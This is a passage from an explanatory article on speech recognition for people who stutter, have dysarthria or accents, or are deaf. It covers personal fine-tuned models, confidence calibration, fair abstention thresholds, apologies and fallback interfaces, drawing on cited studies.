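By the team's calculation, the mild setting reduced cut-offs by 79.1%. It added about 1.2 seconds to each wait. Across 100 commands, someone in the test group would wait about two minutes longer and avoid 19 cut-offs, or about six extra seconds for each one avoided. That seems a good trade for someone who would otherwise have to start again and might block again. A fluent speaker would avoid at most three cut-offs for the same extra wait, which is a reason to make the setting optional, though people would then need to know it exists to benefit from it.

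Lea and colleagues also reduced the test group's average WER from 25.4% to 9.9%. Four fifths of the recogniser's errors had been extra words, often because it transcribed a repeated syllable as a separate word. The team increased the decoder's penalty for adding words and made it rely more on which words usually follow each other, which brought the WER down to about 12.4%. They then deleted filler words and any repetition that a language model scored as unlikely in normal text. The assistant would have carried out the wrong action for 5.4% of commands, down from 10.4%.

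Apple's ordinary updates had reduced errors much less than the adjustments did. Between 2017 and 2022, the system's word error rate (WER) on recordings from all 91 people fell by about a third, from 29.5% to 19.9%. The adjustments, which used recordings from only 50 people, cut the test group's WER by about three fifths. Much of the error gap had apparently persisted because nobody had tuned the system for people who stutter.

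The same adjustments can introduce other errors. A decoder that relies more on likely words may get an unusual surname wrong, and deleting repetitions can turn "so so happy" into "so happy". About a third of the test group still had a WER of 10% or more. The team tested everything on saved recordings, so the results don't capture the effect of waiting for a reply, or of no longer being interrupted by the assistant, which might help users relax.

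Three years later, people surveyed by Toyin and colleagues still commonly complained that assistants stopped listening during a block. Efforts to fix this have since turned to collecting more speech. AImpower.org, a nonprofit that works with people who stutter, joined the Speech Accessibility Project because of the frustrations it kept hearing about, according to the project's *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025). By May 2026 the project was recruiting adults who stutter and, through Gallaudet University, adults who are deaf or hard of hearing (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026).

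Some phones already let the user hold down a button while speaking, so the phone doesn't have to detect when a command has ended. All 27 people in Apple's survey who had used this feature found it useful. But the user has to mark the end of the command, which is easy for most people who stutter but may be impossible for someone who uses voice control because they can't press buttons.

### A recogniser for one person

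A speech recogniser trained on many speakers may still fail someone whose speech is unlike theirs. That person can record sentences with known wording, and developers can use the recordings to train the recogniser further, a process called fine-tuning. This adapts the recogniser to the person's pronunciation while preserving most of what it had already learned about the language.

Google's Project Euphonia did much of the early work on personal models for people with speech disabilities. Condado and Lobo (2026) summarise its results in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*. Fine-tuning on one speaker substantially reduced the word error rate for dysarthric and accented speech, and some personal models did better than human listeners on short phrases. According to Lea and colleagues, those models need 15 to 120 minutes of recordings per person. Personal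 models make more errors on conversation than on short phrases, though adding conversational recordings to the training data helps.

Paulo Condado has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, and most strangers can't understand him. More than 25 years ago, when he was Fernando Lobo's student, a classmate had to repeat his questions so that Lobo could understand them. Lobo gradually learned to understand him, which persuaded both men that his speech had patterns a machine could learn too. In 2026 Condado built his own speech recogniser by fine-tuning Whisper on his own European Portuguese speech.

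He wrote and recorded 765 training and validation items, which came to 3 hours and 22 minutes of audio. To keep the computing manageable, he used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to it. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the adapted table is

W′ = W + 2BA

where B and A are two narrow tables that the software multiplies together. A table with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns has about 1.6 million entries. At the width Condado chose, B and A have about 20,000 between them. That is small enough to train on a desktop computer, in his case a Mac Studio, so the recordings never had to leave his possession.

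Lobo then wrote 100 test sentences without having seen the training sentences, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% with Whisper-large-v3, and from 49.2% to 17.0% with the smaller medium model. Condado also built an app, AVoz, that recognises what he says and repeats it in a synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to people who can't follow his speech.

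Condado and Lobo report that their recogniser does noticeably worse in noisy places. Nobody else has yet followed their method, and Condado has been programming since childhood. They suspect that a personal model is possible for anyone whose family and friends can understand them, but that people with more severe speech disabilities would need to record more speech.

The 3 hours and 22 minutes don't include the time spent writing sentences, resting and starting again. Figures from the Speech Accessibility Project can be used to roughly estimate how long the work took. Recordings in its first contest averaged about eight seconds, so 600 of them make about 80 minutes of audio. Recording that many takes a contributor seven hours, or about five minutes of work per minute of audio. At that rate, Condado's recordings would have taken him about 18 hours. His were longer, which probably saved time,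 but he also had to write them.

Whether 18 hours of recording is worthwhile depends on how badly the recogniser performs without the recordings. Under the earlier simplified calculation for six-word commands, a fall in WER from 30.4% to 12.4% saves between six and seven repeats per command. If each repeat takes ten seconds, the time saved matches the recording time after about 1,000 commands. A speaker whose WER fell from 10% to 5% would need more than 12,000 commands. Many people would give up long before the seventh repeat, so for them the benefit is being able to do the task at all.

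Users may need to make more recordings after the first set. ALS changes a person's speech over time, so a model trained in January may do worse by summer. Condado's model covers only Portuguese, and he expects that English, which he finds much harder to pronounce, would take far more recording. A personal model also doesn't improve other organisations' recognisers, so a surgery's automated receptionist would recognise his speech no better than before.

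Tang and colleagues warn that relying too much on personal models could make disabled people responsible for fixing the technology and distract developers from more basic improvements. This is a fair objection to a company that offers only a recording kit to people its product fails. It applies less to Condado, who wanted to build something for himself and argues that doing so gives a disabled person control over the technology. But the same hours of recording are a burden for someone who needs them to get a service that others receive without effort.

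### Changing the voice instead

AVoz gives a human listener or the surgery's recogniser a voice they are more likely to understand, without changing either of them. In principle, then, Condado could play AVoz's output down the phone to an automated receptionist. But the American Foundation for the Blind's survey found that captioning can transcribe some synthetic voices poorly.

*STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for people who stutter, but with a copy of the speaker's own voice. Whisper first transcribes the stuttered speech. Several copies of a large language model then generate corrections, another selects one or triggers another attempt, and a voice-cloning program reads out the result. Short exchanges take about three seconds. With a small version of Whisper, the process cut the word error rate on recordings of people who stutter from 21.5% to 15.4%.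 A larger recogniser might have achieved some of that reduction by itself.

Two thirds of the 16 people who stutter whom Xu and colleagues interviewed wanted instant correction in situations such as presentations, phone calls and job interviews. But the language model has to infer what the speaker meant, and when it gets this wrong, the listener hears a fluent sentence in the speaker's own voice that the speaker never said. The listener has no sign of the error, so the speaker has to catch it. Condado listens to AVoz's output and repeats himself when it is wrong, which takes attention and would not work for someone who can't hear well.

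Accent conversion changes a call-centre worker's pronunciation in real time, so that an American customer, for example, hears an accent closer to their own. The customer finds the call easier to follow, and the employer may get shorter calls. The worker may have to repeat herself less and may face less abuse about her accent. She also no longer has to put on an accent for a whole shift.

However, she may lose control over how she sounds. If her employer switches the software on, she can't easily tell what the customer heard or whether a conversion error caused a misunderstanding. Customers also lose the chance to get used to her accent, as Lobo got used to Condado's speech. Lin and colleagues describe speech systems that enforce standard-language norms as demanding "acoustic assimilation". Accent conversion literally assimilates the sound of her speech, which spares her the effort but keeps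 the assumption that her accent is the problem.

Some people who stutter similarly object to software that makes them sound fluent. Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters, writes that pauses and hesitations "carry semantic weight" (quoted by Tang and colleagues). Condado prefers his own voice to a synthetic one, and with AVoz people hear his voice first and the synthetic voice afterwards. He and Lobo hope that listeners will eventually learn to understand him without the app. A call-centre system could likewise let the worker turn conversion on for a difficult call and off for the rest. Having that control makes a great deal of difference to whether she gains or loses from the system.

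### Surveillance and control of the recordings

Better recognition of a group's speech also makes that group easier to monitor. A government or employer searching thousands of hours of phone calls for certain words will miss many of those words if its software transcribes the callers badly. Training the software on more of the group's speech would remove this accidental protection. The training recordings also carry risks, since a voice can identify a person and a stutter or slurred speech can reveal a health condition.

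Some people who stutter want their community to decide how others use recordings of its speech. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Govern With, Not For*, interviewed eight stuttering advocates and experts and surveyed 149 people who stutter in China and the United States. Participants in both countries favoured uses that directly help people who stutter, such as better speech recognition, over commercial or opaque uses. They also wanted regular updates on who was using their speech, and thought a single consent form was not enough. The respondents came through advocacy and support groups, so they may have thought about these questions more than other people who stutter.

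Community control can go further than a right to withdraw. *Stuttering advocates data insights* describes a project that plans to collect about 50 hours of English stuttered speech while giving the stuttering community power over the work. Members could, for example, refuse a company that wanted to build a tool to screen out job applicants who stutter. But Li and colleagues note that small, understaffed organisations struggle to provide the continuous updates and strong security that contributors ask for. Unless somebody pays community members to govern the recordings, this work therefore adds to the burden they already bear.

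The best reply to the surveillance objection is that poor recognition is unreliable protection. It doesn't stop anyone from recording a call, and a bad transcript can attribute statements to the caller that they never made. Whisper's fabricated references to violence would be far more dangerous in a police file than in captions. Poor recognition also makes daily life harder for people who need voice control. Keeping software bad at understanding them would limit surveillance by prolonging that hardship, while direct limits on who may record and search calls would protect fluent speakers as well.

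Community control is still necessary, but it has limits. Communities can stop a company from using their recordings to identify people or clone their voices. They have much less power over a speech recogniser that has already been trained on those recordings, because the same model that takes dictation can transcribe a tapped phone call. Deleting a recording after a contributor withdraws doesn't by itself change a model trained on it.

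Privacy law can also keep people out of the training data. The Speech Accessibility Project can't enrol residents of Texas, Washington or its home state of Illinois because of state privacy laws. Condado avoided the problem by keeping his recordings and his model on his own computer. He and Lobo cite the accessibility researcher Jacob Wobbrock's concern that disabled people may have to give up more privacy than others to benefit from AI. Training at home avoids that loss of privacy, but for now it requires a powerful computer and someone who knows how to use it.

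## Admitting uncertainty

Even Condado's personal recogniser gets about one word in eight wrong. When a system can't avoid errors, people often ask it to at least admit uncertainty, which can mean four things. Suppose a caller orders sertraline, an antidepressant, from a pharmacy's phone line, and the recogniser's best guess is cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The software may give the guess a low confidence score that stays inside the system. It may reveal the uncertainty by asking "Did you say cetirizine?" It may abstain, discarding the guess and asking the caller to repeat the name. Or it may apologise and accept the blame after the wrong tablets arrive.

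A system can score its confidence in a guess, ask the caller to confirm the guess, or refuse to act on it, and it can do any one of these without the others. Plenty of software computes a score and never shows it, and a system can play a recorded "sorry" without computing a score. A hidden score requires nothing of the caller, a question requires a yes or no, and a refusal requires saying the name again. The question and the refusal help only if the score is low when the guess is wrong.

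### Whether the scores are right

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. In Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, the standard is that output with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the output into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

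expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of output in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose 60 of 100 words have an average confidence of 95%, and 54 of them (90%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and only 20 (50%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percentage points.

Good calibration isn't enough to find errors, because the confidence scores also need to separate right words from wrong ones. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time and gives every word a confidence score of 90% has a calibration error of zero, but readers can't use its scores to choose which words to check.

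Huo and colleagues tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. Its confidence scores stayed reasonably well calibrated in moderate noise, even after its accuracy had started to fall. In heavy noise, 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1% of its output was wrong but had a confidence above 70%. The researchers had already removed the most obvious invented text, so such text can't be the main explanation for these confident errors.

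They then trained a small add-on to spot output that was probably overconfident and lower its score. The calibration error in heavy noise fell from 8.6 points to 3.6, and the share of confident errors fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. But the scores were hardly better for separating right output from wrong. With the threshold set so that the share of wrong output accepted equalled the share of right output rejected, that share fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

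### Whether the scores help people find errors

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran nine speech recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold and checked how many flags marked real errors. The table shows five of the nine recognisers.

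| System | WER | Average confidence | Errors flagged | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 99% | 50% | 49% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 92% | 36% | 46% |
| Whisper | 8% | 94% | 54% | 48% |
| IBM | 15% | 87% | 60% | 52% |
| Google | 24% | 94% | 50% | 41% |

For every 100 wrong words, Whisper's confidence scores would flag about 54, along with nearly 60 correct words. Google's average confidence was the same as Whisper's, though Google's word error rate was three times as high.

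Real products would probably do worse. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript separately, which requires the correct transcript. They also had to leave out 7,489 missing words, because a word the system never wrote has no score. Missing words accounted for most of the damage when Zoom's service transcribed whispered speech, and highlighting uncertain words would not have revealed them.

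The team then asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while the recording played once. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The sparser underlining influenced people, who were more likely to edit underlined words than others, but it didn't improve their transcripts.

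The task was harder than ordinary editing because nobody could replay the recording. Someone with more time might benefit from the underlining. On the other hand, all the participants could hear well. A deaf person reading captions can't listen again to check whether an underlined word is wrong.

### Calibration for different speakers

These averages could hide large differences between speakers. Kuhn and colleagues note that confidence measures tend to become less reliable as accuracy falls, so people whose speech is often misrecognized may also get the least reliable warnings. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this for speech-to-text that compares calibration by accent, dialect or disability. Such a test would not need new recordings, because researchers who measure error rates on a collection such as Fair-Speech could save the confidence scores from the same run, where the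 system provides them, and compare the groups.

The nearest evidence comes from speaker verification, in which software decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Banks use it to let customers into their accounts. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) tested 12 versions of such a system on 159 men from nine countries, all speaking English. The systems told speakers apart about equally well in every accent, but their calibration was much worse for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents, which were rare in the training data.

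For the rarer accents, the scores were mostly too high, so a shared threshold accepted different people as the same person far more often. A bank customer with an Indian accent would therefore have less protection against an impostor with a similar accent, and no error message would warn him.

Estevez and Ferrer removed most of the calibration error by giving each nationality equal weight when training the part of the system that computes the scores. This didn't make the scores worse for the common accents. When they left Indian speakers out of that training, calibration for Indian accents became as bad as before, so the fix apparently works only for accents that someone has thought to include. The study had 17 to 19 men per accent and no women, so its estimates of the gaps are imprecise. It also tested a system that recognises voices, and one that recognises words may behave differently.

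### When a system should decline

A threshold turns confidence into abstention: the system answers if the score is high enough and otherwise declines. Where to put the threshold depends on what each outcome costs. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *W* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a refusal, the expected cost of answering is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Answering is better when that is less than *R*, or when

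*p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *W*

If sending the wrong medicine is 50 times as bad as making the caller repeat its name, the pharmacy's system should answer only when it is more than 98% sure. If playing the wrong song is twice as bad as asking for a repeat, a music system needs to be only 50% sure. Repeating is harder for someone who may block on the word again, so the system should use a lower threshold for her, even for the same request. These thresholds work only if the system's confidence scores are accurate. If the pharmacy's system is right only 70% of the time when its score is 98%, it will often send the wrong medicine.

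A speech system can leave a blank where it can't make out a word and transcribe the rest, instead of refusing the whole sentence. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest version of Whisper to do this. To decide how much to penalize a blank, they collected 980 judgments from 42 people who compared transcripts containing errors with transcripts containing blanks. In the scoring that best fit these judgments, a right word earns 1 point, a wrong word loses 1 and a blank loses about 0.5, so the system should write down any word with more than a one in four chance of being right.

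That seems a low bar. The participants could see the correct transcript and chose the version they considered more reliable. They didn't have to fill in the blanks or live with the errors, and a patient would presumably want a much higher bar for a drug name.

On clean audiobooks, blanking out low-confidence words raised the average score only from 0.860 to 0.865, while training the model to leave blanks raised it to 0.881. The gain was much larger in noise, and larger still on speech that mixes English and Mandarin. On the mixed speech, though, the training also taught the model to recognise more words, so only part of the gain came from leaving blanks. Huang and colleagues don't report results for different groups of speakers.

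### How abstention can widen the gap

Letting a system decline to answer when it is least sure usually raises its average accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this can do little for the people the system serves worst, or even make the answers they receive less accurate. They tested models on five tasks: identifying hair colour in photographs, telling waterbirds from land birds, finding fluid around the lungs in X-rays, spotting toxic comments, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models declined more often.

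The group with the lowest accuracy did much less well. On the sentence task, when the model declined to answer in half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On three other tasks, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the hair colour task, it fell steadily, because the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

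The X-ray task shows how a model can be confident and wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Having the model decline uncertain cases doesn't help this patient, because the model is confident in its wrong answer. A speech recogniser could make a similar mistake if its decoder confidently replaces a sentence that follows a dialect's grammar with a more common one.

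The arithmetic is simple. If *C* is the number of correct answers left after the system declines some, and *E* the number of errors left, then

accuracy on answered requests = *C* ÷ (*C* + *E*)

Declining raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the group's errors than of its correct answers. Consider an invented phone line that receives 100 requests from each of two groups:

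| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if it always answers | 5 | 25 |
| Requests it declines | 5 | 20 |
| Declined requests it would have got wrong | 4 | 5 |
| Declined requests it would have got right | 1 | 15 |
| Accuracy if it always answers | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the requests it answers | 98.9% | 75% |

For group A, the system removes four fifths of the errors and about 1% of the correct answers. For group B, it removes a fifth of each, as it would if it declined a fifth of requests at random. Group B's members are refused four times as often as group A's, and the answers they do get are no more accurate than before. The number of people understood at the first attempt, out of 100 in each group, falls from 75 to 60 in group B and from 95 to 94 in group A. If the company looked only at the total, it would see accuracy rise from 85% to 88%.

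A better score would fix only part of this. Suppose the system caught errors as well for group B as for group A, declining 20 of the 25 errors along with 5 correct answers. Group B's accuracy would rise to 93.3%, but the system would refuse group B's members five times as often as group A's. As long as the recogniser makes more errors with one group, accurate warnings will also be more frequent for that group.

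Jones and colleagues also prove that, for a common family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining more often raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below. That could matter for people with severe dysarthria, since commercial services transcribed only about a tenth of their phrases perfectly. But a recogniser may well have low confidence in badly slurred speech. The distribution then wouldn't be symmetric, and the proof wouldn't apply. None of the five tasks involved speech, so it is still unknown how often abstaining has this effect in speech recognition.

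### Making refusals fairer

The most direct remedy is to make the system more equally accurate across groups before letting it abstain. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to reduce error for the worst-performing group. Abstention then raised accuracy for every group at similar rates, though small gaps remained on two tasks. This training requires a group label for each example, and speech datasets often lack those labels.

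Developers can also change the threshold without changing the model. Lin and colleagues describe a speaker verification system with separate thresholds for men, women and children of different ages, which wrongly rejected fewer people in the groups that a shared threshold had disadvantaged. They also describe a voice-disorder detector whose scores were miscalibrated by age and gender, although the overall figures did not show this. Its developers corrected the scores for each group without retraining the detector.

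A phone system would have to know the caller's group to use separate thresholds. Guessing the group from the voice adds another possible error, and some callers would object. An optional setting avoids the guess but helps only callers who find it. In the worked example, moving the threshold also can't make group B's answers more accurate, because the score contains no information about which ones are wrong. Without a better score, the company could at best refuse group B less often and spare its members pointless repeats.

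In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) adjust a finished model to match the refusal rate an operator chooses for each group. The operator could refuse a disadvantaged group more often so that human experts see more of its cases. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that this assumes somebody handles the refused cases accurately and fairly. When a phone line asks a caller to try again, the caller has to handle the refused case herself.

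Another approach is for the model to decline decisions that look unfair, even when it is confident. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system that compares each person with similar people in a favoured group and passes suspicious decisions to a human reviewer, with reasons. This comparison doesn't suit transcription, because each speaker has said something different. It might suit the job applicant whose accent lowers her score, because a confidence threshold would let through an unfair score if the model was confident in it.

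### Withholding an answer or flagging it

Instead of declining to answer, a system can give the answer with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches under UK law. In its examples, a lender or judge uses a model that predicts whether someone will default on a loan or reoffend. "Selective abstention" hides uncertain predictions from the human, while "selective friction" shows every prediction and marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag.

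Withholding uncertain predictions and flagging them could both amount to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good enough justification. Models are often less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so a single uncertainty threshold can withhold or flag a larger share of those groups' predictions. People whose predictions are withheld go through a separate process that may be slower and less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that flagging is easier to defend legally, because everyone goes through the same process and the human still sees the prediction. An organisation that withholds predictions would have to explain why it couldn't use flags, better calibration or separate thresholds instead.

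Sargeant and colleagues are making a legal argument, and they don't claim that flagging uncertain predictions leads to better decisions. They worry most that a lender will see a favourable but uncertain prediction and use the flag as a reason to refuse the loan. They cite research in which most lenders who overruled a model did no better than chance or favoured people who already had an advantage.

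UK public authorities also have a duty to look into possible discrimination before they use a system. Sargeant and colleagues think a public body is unlikely to meet this duty if it buys a tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups. The duty covers race and disability, though not accent as such.

A phone system that is unsure what a caller said can ask them to confirm its best guess. "Did you say cetirizine?" takes a yes or no, which is usually easier to say and to recognise than a drug name. The question also tells the caller what the system heard. But a caller who isn't listening closely may agree to the wrong name, and someone who has to reject five wrong guesses in a row would be better off with another way to answer.

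### What "please repeat that" costs

Asking callers to repeat a request can prevent a silent failure, but it gives them more work. That work is worthwhile for the caller who would otherwise have received the wrong tablets, but it doesn't benefit callers the system had already understood. In the worked example, those callers account for 15 of group B's 20 refusals but only one of group A's five. Someone in group B who makes ten requests a day has to repeat two of them on average, and 1.5 of those repeats are unnecessary.

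*Designing for Harm Reduction*, an interview study by Wenzel and her colleague Geoff Kaufman, shows that voice assistants' errors can also damage relationships. Wenzel and Kaufman call this relational harm. The 16 participants spoke several languages or identified with more than one culture. One missed important meetings because Google Assistant had put them in his calendar wrongly, and his colleagues blamed him. Another's grandmother kept ringing the wrong people through Siri. The family insisted that she was saying the commands wrong, until they visited and found that she wasn't.

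Both stories also involve a loss of service, since the man went back to a paper diary and the grandmother to a flip phone. A third harm is the extra work of repeating or changing one's speech. The fourth, harm to identity and culture, includes having to mispronounce relatives' names to get the assistant to call them. One man couldn't add Indian spices to his shopping list in either English or Hindi, and wondered whether he needed "accent training". The last two are emotional harm and physical danger, as when a driver who doesn't know the way has to argue with the navigation system.

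Asking the speaker to repeat a name can reduce some of these harms and add to others. A question before each call might have stopped the grandmother ringing the wrong people and spared her the blame. But it also makes more work for someone who has already said the name three times, and it may distract a driver at a bad moment.

Participants therefore wanted short repairs. If the assistant has understood everything about a lunch reminder except the time, it could ask "For what time should I set the lunch reminder?" or offer a choice between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. To do either, the system must identify which word is in doubt. The blanks in Huang and colleagues' transcripts are meant to mark such words. A choice helps only if the right answer is among the options, which is less likely for an unusual surname than for a time of day.

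Wenzel and Kaufman also recommend an occasional friendly remark that affirms something about the user, such as a compliment on their taste in music. They advise against remarks about the user's ethnicity or language, which may draw attention to what the error has made uncomfortable. Several participants disliked the idea of friendly remarks, and one said that personal comments from a machine could be "very agitating". The researchers had not yet tested any of these repairs, and most participants were young adults and students, so the suggestions are a starting point for experiments.

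### Apologies and blame

Wenzel and Kaufman's other main recommendation is to redirect blame by attributing the error to the assistant, never to the user. "I misheard the name" does this without the ambiguity of "I didn't understand what you said". *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) found that users blamed themselves for some kinds of failure but not others.

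Experiments suggest that people prefer an apology that accepts blame. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes one in which people shopped online with a simulated smart speaker that made mistakes. They preferred a serious apology that accepted blame to apologies that lacked seriousness, blame or both. According to *Designing for Harm Reduction*, people also find assistants that apologise this way more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from the error.

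The best wording for an apology depends on the error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to compare apologies from text chatbots in written scenarios. Overall, they preferred apologies that explained the mistake and disliked routine ones. But when the chatbot had shown bias, they preferred an apology that expressed empathy, and some didn't think the bias called for an apology. A company that tests its wording only on people who rarely experience bias could easily choose the wrong wording for people who experience it more often.

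These experiments measured what people thought of the assistant or the apology, so they don't show that an apology saves anyone effort. A long apology also adds to the wait. If the system refuses one person 20 times in 100 requests and another person five times, the first hears "sorry" four times as often, and even a good apology may start to sound routine. An explanation also has to be true. If the system attributes the failure to background noise when it actually had little training on the caller's accent, she may move to a quieter room and fail again.

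Accepting blame can also involve paying for the error. In the shopping experiment from *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, the assistant offered some customers a $10 credit instead of an apology. Unlike an apology, a credit shifts part of the cost of an error to the company and gives it a reason to make fewer errors, though the company can pay only for errors it knows about.

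## Keeping a failing system usable

The caller who wanted sertraline still needs her tablets, however well the pharmacy's phone line apologizes for mishearing her. Whether she gets them depends on what the line lets her do next.

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it loses some function when a part fails but can still do its main job. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, use the example of a lift, which has to reach every floor, open and close its doors and keep passengers safe. Everything else, including answering the buttons, is an extra. If the software that works out where people want to go breaks down, the lift stops at every floor, so passengers still get where they are going, but the ride takes longer.

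They measure this by counting combinations of working and broken parts. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, and

resistance to complete failure = log₂(number of combinations in which the system still works) ÷ n

The score is 0 if every part has to work and close to 1 if almost any part will do. Suppose the pharmacy takes orders by speech, keypad and text message. One working route is enough, so the system works in seven of the eight combinations of working and broken routes, and scores 0.94. But a man who can't use his hands and whose speech the recogniser never gets right can't use any of the routes, even when all three work, so he needs a person to take his order.

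The engineering model also assumes that a broken part stops producing output, so the rest of the system can detect the failure. Shelton and Koopman explicitly exclude parts that produce wrong information in the right format. That happens in a silent failure, when "cetirizine" arrives looking like any other order, and the system cannot degrade gracefully until somebody notices the error.

A useful test for perception failures is whether the particular user can still finish the task, how much extra effort it takes, and whether they have to start again.

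### Saving what was said and fixing the rest

The simplest way to spare people from starting again is to keep whatever the system has already got right. *Accessible voice UX*, a guide from the accessibility consultancy CANAXESS, recommends this, along with letting people correct one part of a request without speaking again. If a caller gives her name, date of birth and medicine, and the system mishears only the medicine, she should have to repeat only that.

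But a system that keeps correct information can also keep errors. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), three voice agents negotiated freight rates with a program that played a trucker's recorded lines. In one line, the trucker corrected himself: "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Two of the agents, built with the Pipecat and LiveKit software, passed a transcript to a language model, and the transcript usually lacked the "five hundred". Of the 12 replies that revealed which amount these agents were using, 11 used 18,000. GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in speech directly, used 18,500 in all seven of its replies that revealed the amount.

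In another 14 replies, the Pipecat and LiveKit agents made a counteroffer or gave no amount, so a real trucker couldn't have known which number they had. Saving a caller's earlier answers doesn't help him unless the system reads them back.

Repairing a single word takes less effort than repeating a sentence, provided the system prompts for the right word. In one example from Parashar and colleagues, the software prompted a speaker to repeat something it had transcribed correctly. The speaker answered "Menu", and the repair then deleted a correct "menu" from the transcript.

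People who dictate have to find the errors themselves. Participants in *VoiceAlign* (2026) learned to select a word by voice and then say a command such as "delete that", and mostly spelled words out only as a last resort. When they got annoyed, the software sometimes typed their complaints into the document. In *StepWrite* (2025), several non-native speakers had a printed list of Microsoft Word's voice commands but gave up on them because they misfired so often. Voice repair fails these users because their corrections go through the same recogniser that made the error.

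Offering choices partly avoids this problem. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (2026) proposes showing likely alternatives for a doubtful word as text or pictures, or playing back the audio clip. It cites earlier research in which people corrected dictation faster after switching to another way of entering the word. A picture can separate "kettle" from "cattle", but it would help little with two medicines that both come as white tablets. A blind user also can't use an on-screen list unless the software reads it aloud.

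Even with a yes-or-no question, an agent can mistake a sign of attention for agreement. In 15 further calls per agent, Popoca Moran and colleagues' program sometimes said "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking, as people do to show they are listening. Pipecat registered a deal straight after such an "ok" in three calls and LiveKit in two. In one of these five calls, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen", the program said "ok", and the agent closed the deal at 16,500. The log contained the agent's whole question, including the part it never said aloud, so anyone checking it would think the trucker had agreed.

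These are small counts under default settings, and both frameworks have options that might prevent the problem. The researchers recommend that the software check, before closing a deal, that the caller heard the full amount and accepted it with more than an "ok". That would add a question to every successful call, which seems worthwhile when money or medicine is at stake.

### An Echo Show, three ways

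A touchscreen is the obvious fallback for someone a speech recogniser can't understand. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) compared touch with speech in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*. They asked 20 deaf, deafblind and hard-of-hearing adults to do ten tasks, such as changing the colour of a light, in each of three ways with an Amazon Echo Show.

In the first method, participants spoke to the device themselves. In the second, they spoke to a camera, and a researcher in another room repeated their commands to the device. The researcher stood in for commercial re-speaking software, which would have needed hours of training on each person's voice. The third method used a tablet on which a language model suggested commands. Participants could tap "Set", then "Set a timer", then a length of time, or type the command instead.

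| | Own speech | Human re-speaker | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Time to give a command and get a response | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 8–10 seconds |
| Participants who found it easiest | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The differences in usability were not statistically significant, but with 20 participants whose scores varied widely, only a large difference would have reached significance. The averages also combine people with different needs. Alexa made no errors for half of the participants, so for them the touchscreen mostly adds a wait. Two others had a word error rate of 100% and often couldn't wake the device, so a touchscreen that takes ten seconds is far better for them than speech that never works.

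More than half of the participants rated touch a poor alternative to speech, even though it had the highest average score. Some disliked the delay or couldn't find the option they wanted. When the exact percentage wasn't available, one person refused a near match, while another didn't mind a difference of five points. Touch also needs a free hand and a screen within reach. A participant whose voice Alexa had failed to recognise wanted to be able to shout for an ambulance after a fall, when a tablet across the room would be out of reach. Others suggested sign language, gestures or eye tracking, which could also help some people who can't type and whose speech the system can't recognise.

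The re-speaker was a best case, since a trained person probably understands deaf speech better than current software does. Even so, the delay left one participant unsure whether to repeat the command. DeVries and colleagues had expected re-speaking to be a necessary stopgap, but now find it much less attractive than having the device recognise deaf speech directly.

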